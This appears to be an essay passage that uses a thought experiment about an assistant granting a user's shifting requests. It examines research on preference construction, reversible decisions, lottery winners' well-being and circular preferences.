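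If Slovic is right, some of Mara's revisions are answers to different questions. "Which would you rather do tonight?" and "How much is an early night worth to you?" may produce opposite rankings even if nothing about her has changed. An assistant that keeps rewording its questions will keep getting different answers. If it always used the same wording, her answers might be steady, but they might reflect the wording more than her preferences. A better method is to ask in two ways and tell her if the answers conflict.

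Not every finding of this kind has held up. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir described a custody dispute between an average parent and one with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. When he asked whom to award custody to, 64% chose the second parent, but 55% also chose that parent when he asked whom to deny custody. If the two questions were equivalent, these shares would add up to about 100%. Other researchers repeated his eight problems with about a thousand people in 2021 and found no consistent effect. *Choosing, rejecting and closely replicating, 30 years later*, a commentary on that work, objects that exactly repeating an old experiment can mislead because its details may mean something different today. That may be true, but an effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for claims about how people generally form preferences.

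Making a choice may also change later preferences. In one Swedish experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People detected no more than a third of the swaps. When they chose again between the same faces, they were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected. An assistant that told Mara she had always liked crime drama might likewise lead her to like it.

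But the belief that choosing something generally makes people like it more is less secure. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) identifies serious flaws in the earlier evidence and reports no support for the belief in tests using lotteries for real money. A lottery's prizes and odds are written down, though, so people may have to construct less of their preference than when they judge a face. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* (Nitsch and Kalenscher, 2021) investigates a more ordinary cause of inconsistency, imperfect memory. Mara may rank two series differently on Thursday because she has forgotten what bored her about one of them.

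### Why keeping a choice open can prevent contentment

Mara can cancel any instruction immediately. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether being able to reverse a choice makes people more satisfied with it. They taught Harvard students to print photographs, then had each student make two prints and give one up. Students were randomly assigned either to have a few days in which they could swap or to make a final choice. Over the following days, those who couldn't swap came to like the print they had kept more than those who could swap did. A difference remained about a week after the chance to swap had ended. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, didn't expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

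The second experiment told students whether they could swap only after they had chosen, so knowing that the decision was final could not have made them choose more carefully. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then chose between their third and fourth favorites to take home. Half of them only predicted their later rankings, and the other half ranked the posters again 15 minutes later. In this second group, people with a final choice moved their poster up by 0.71 places on average, while people who had a month to exchange it moved theirs down by 0.07.

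Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions to 89 other people and asked which they would prefer to join. About 66% chose the version that allowed an exchange, in which people had ended up less satisfied. An assistant that satisfied this preference would probably have made them slightly less happy with their posters, which supports, on a very small scale, the claim that indulgence harms people.

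The comparison of actual rankings involved only 29 people, and even fewer people in the photography experiment reported how they really felt. Later studies mostly test explanations for the effect rather than exactly repeating the original experiments, but they point in the same direction. *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that after a final choice, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one come to mind more easily, while the opposite tends to happen after a reversible choice. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), people who could still change their minds felt more regret and had less working memory available, apparently because they kept thinking about the decision. In *Spoilt for choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012), people chose a drawing implement. Those who expected to be able to change it thought more about the alternatives, which partly explained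 their lower satisfaction. This difference in thoughts disappeared when another task kept their minds busy. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), describes the evidence that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied as unequivocal.

People may also regret a decision more if they actually change their minds. Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* describes experiments by Geir Kirkebøen and colleagues, including one in which 109 students proposed how to divide a sum of money and a computer accepted or rejected the offer. Half of the students could revise their offer first. Those who revised it regretted their final offer more than those who could have revised it but didn't. The same pattern appeared in two other games, even when the people who revised did equally well or better. These people chose to revise, so they may have been less sure from the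 start. Kirkebøen also says that revising usually improves decisions. Mara's regrets could therefore increase while her decisions get better, and an assistant that counted her complaints would wrongly conclude that her decisions were getting worse.

This research suggests that the assistant in the thought experiment may cause some of the restlessness it has to deal with. Mara never has to live with a rule long enough to look for its merits, so binding her to each one for a fixed period, such as a month, might help her accept it. However, the evidence concerns prints, posters and pens, and Gilbert and Ebert think reversibility can be worth having when someone might make a dreadful mistake, for example about a job or a marriage. The risk of such a mistake is also a reason to try the reversible option first.

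The photography experiment also provides some evidence that people don't revise their wants endlessly. Only one of the students who could exchange a print for free did so. The others kept theirs, although having the option made them less fond of it than they might have been.

### What happened to lottery winners

People who think satisfaction always fades often cite a 1978 study of lottery winners. The psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million, and 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others rated theirs at 3.82, which wasn't a reliable difference. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as eating breakfast, talking with a friend and watching television. Brickman thought people get used to good fortune and that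 ordinary pleasures seem dull beside a great one.

The sample was too small to show that winning made no lasting difference. If happiness varied by about one point within each group, the difference between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of half a point. Brickman also didn't know how happy the winners had been before they won.

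Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) had much better data in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They surveyed many Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. Because chance decides who wins, the comparison gives a good estimate of the money's effect. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

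According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary by SOFI, the Stockholm institute where Lindqvist works, survey participants separately rated how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their life "all in all". They also answered questions about anxiety, sleep and concentration. People can judge that their life is going better without feeling much happier from day to day. The result may disappoint a hedonist, but it should encourage someone who cares about what people endorse on reflection, because the winners still considered their lives better many years later.

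So satisfaction with life as a whole doesn't always fade. The early study is still weak evidence that some everyday pleasures lose their appeal, and the Swedish results don't rule out that people's moods adapt more than their judgments do.

A lottery prize also differs from a granted wish because the winner can spend any remaining money on something else when their interests change. Mara's guitar only took up space once she lost interest in it. Follow-up questions in the Swedish study indicated that satisfaction with personal finances was an important part of the gain. This fits Hobbes's view that people want above all to secure the means to satisfy their future desires. If that explains the gain, a reliable assistant might make Mara more satisfied with her life even while she keeps changing what she asks it for. Nothing in the study suggests that the winners stopped wanting new things.

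### Going in circles

Wants could also fail to settle because they form a circle. Suppose Mara prefers guitar lessons to a streaming subscription, a gym membership to the lessons, and the subscription to the gym membership. Each switch costs her 1, and each time she thinks switching is worth more than that. She starts with the subscription, and the assistant grants every request.

| Switches granted | What she has | Total cost |
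|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | C | 2 |
| 3 | A | 3 |
| 6 | A | 6 |
| 30 | A | 30 |

After 30 switches she has her original subscription and is 30 worse off, although she preferred every step to staying where she was. An assistant that judged each request separately would count 30 successes. Philosophers call this a money pump and often use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The assistant can see that something has gone wrong without deciding whether that's right, because she could have kept her original subscription without paying to switch.

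The assistant could apply the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for a different case, and refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Her third request would give her A at a total cost of 3, which is worse than the A she started with. Refusing it would limit her loss to 2, but she would have grounds to complain because she would be left with C when she still prefers A. The assistant would do better to show her the whole circle before the first switch, much as Arbital advises for circular tastes in pizza, and ask her to choose just once from all three options, though she may find that hard.

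How common such circles are is hard to tell, because random errors can produce similar ones. Suppose someone has a consistent ranking of three options but has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one each time she compares two of them. Her three answers will form a circle 16% of the time. With a 5% chance of error, they will do so almost 5% of the time. Researchers therefore have to ask the same people many times to find out whether a circle persists.

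In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of bets from a set of five, in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. People tended to take the larger prize when the odds were almost the same, but the better odds when they were far apart. Someone who follows both habits can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky found stable circular preferences in most of the eight students he tested, but he had selected them from 18 because they had already shown signs of circular choices. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues examined results of this kind with better statistics and ran a similar experiment. They concluded that people's choices mostly fit consistent rankings that vary from one moment to the next.

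That makes a lasting circle seem unusual, though there is no reliable estimate of how often one occurs in everyday choices. People outside the laboratory may also notice the pattern. Mara would probably suspect that something was wrong by the second or third time she paid to get her old subscription back, unless each switch cost so little and the assistant made it so quickly that she never had to add up the charges.
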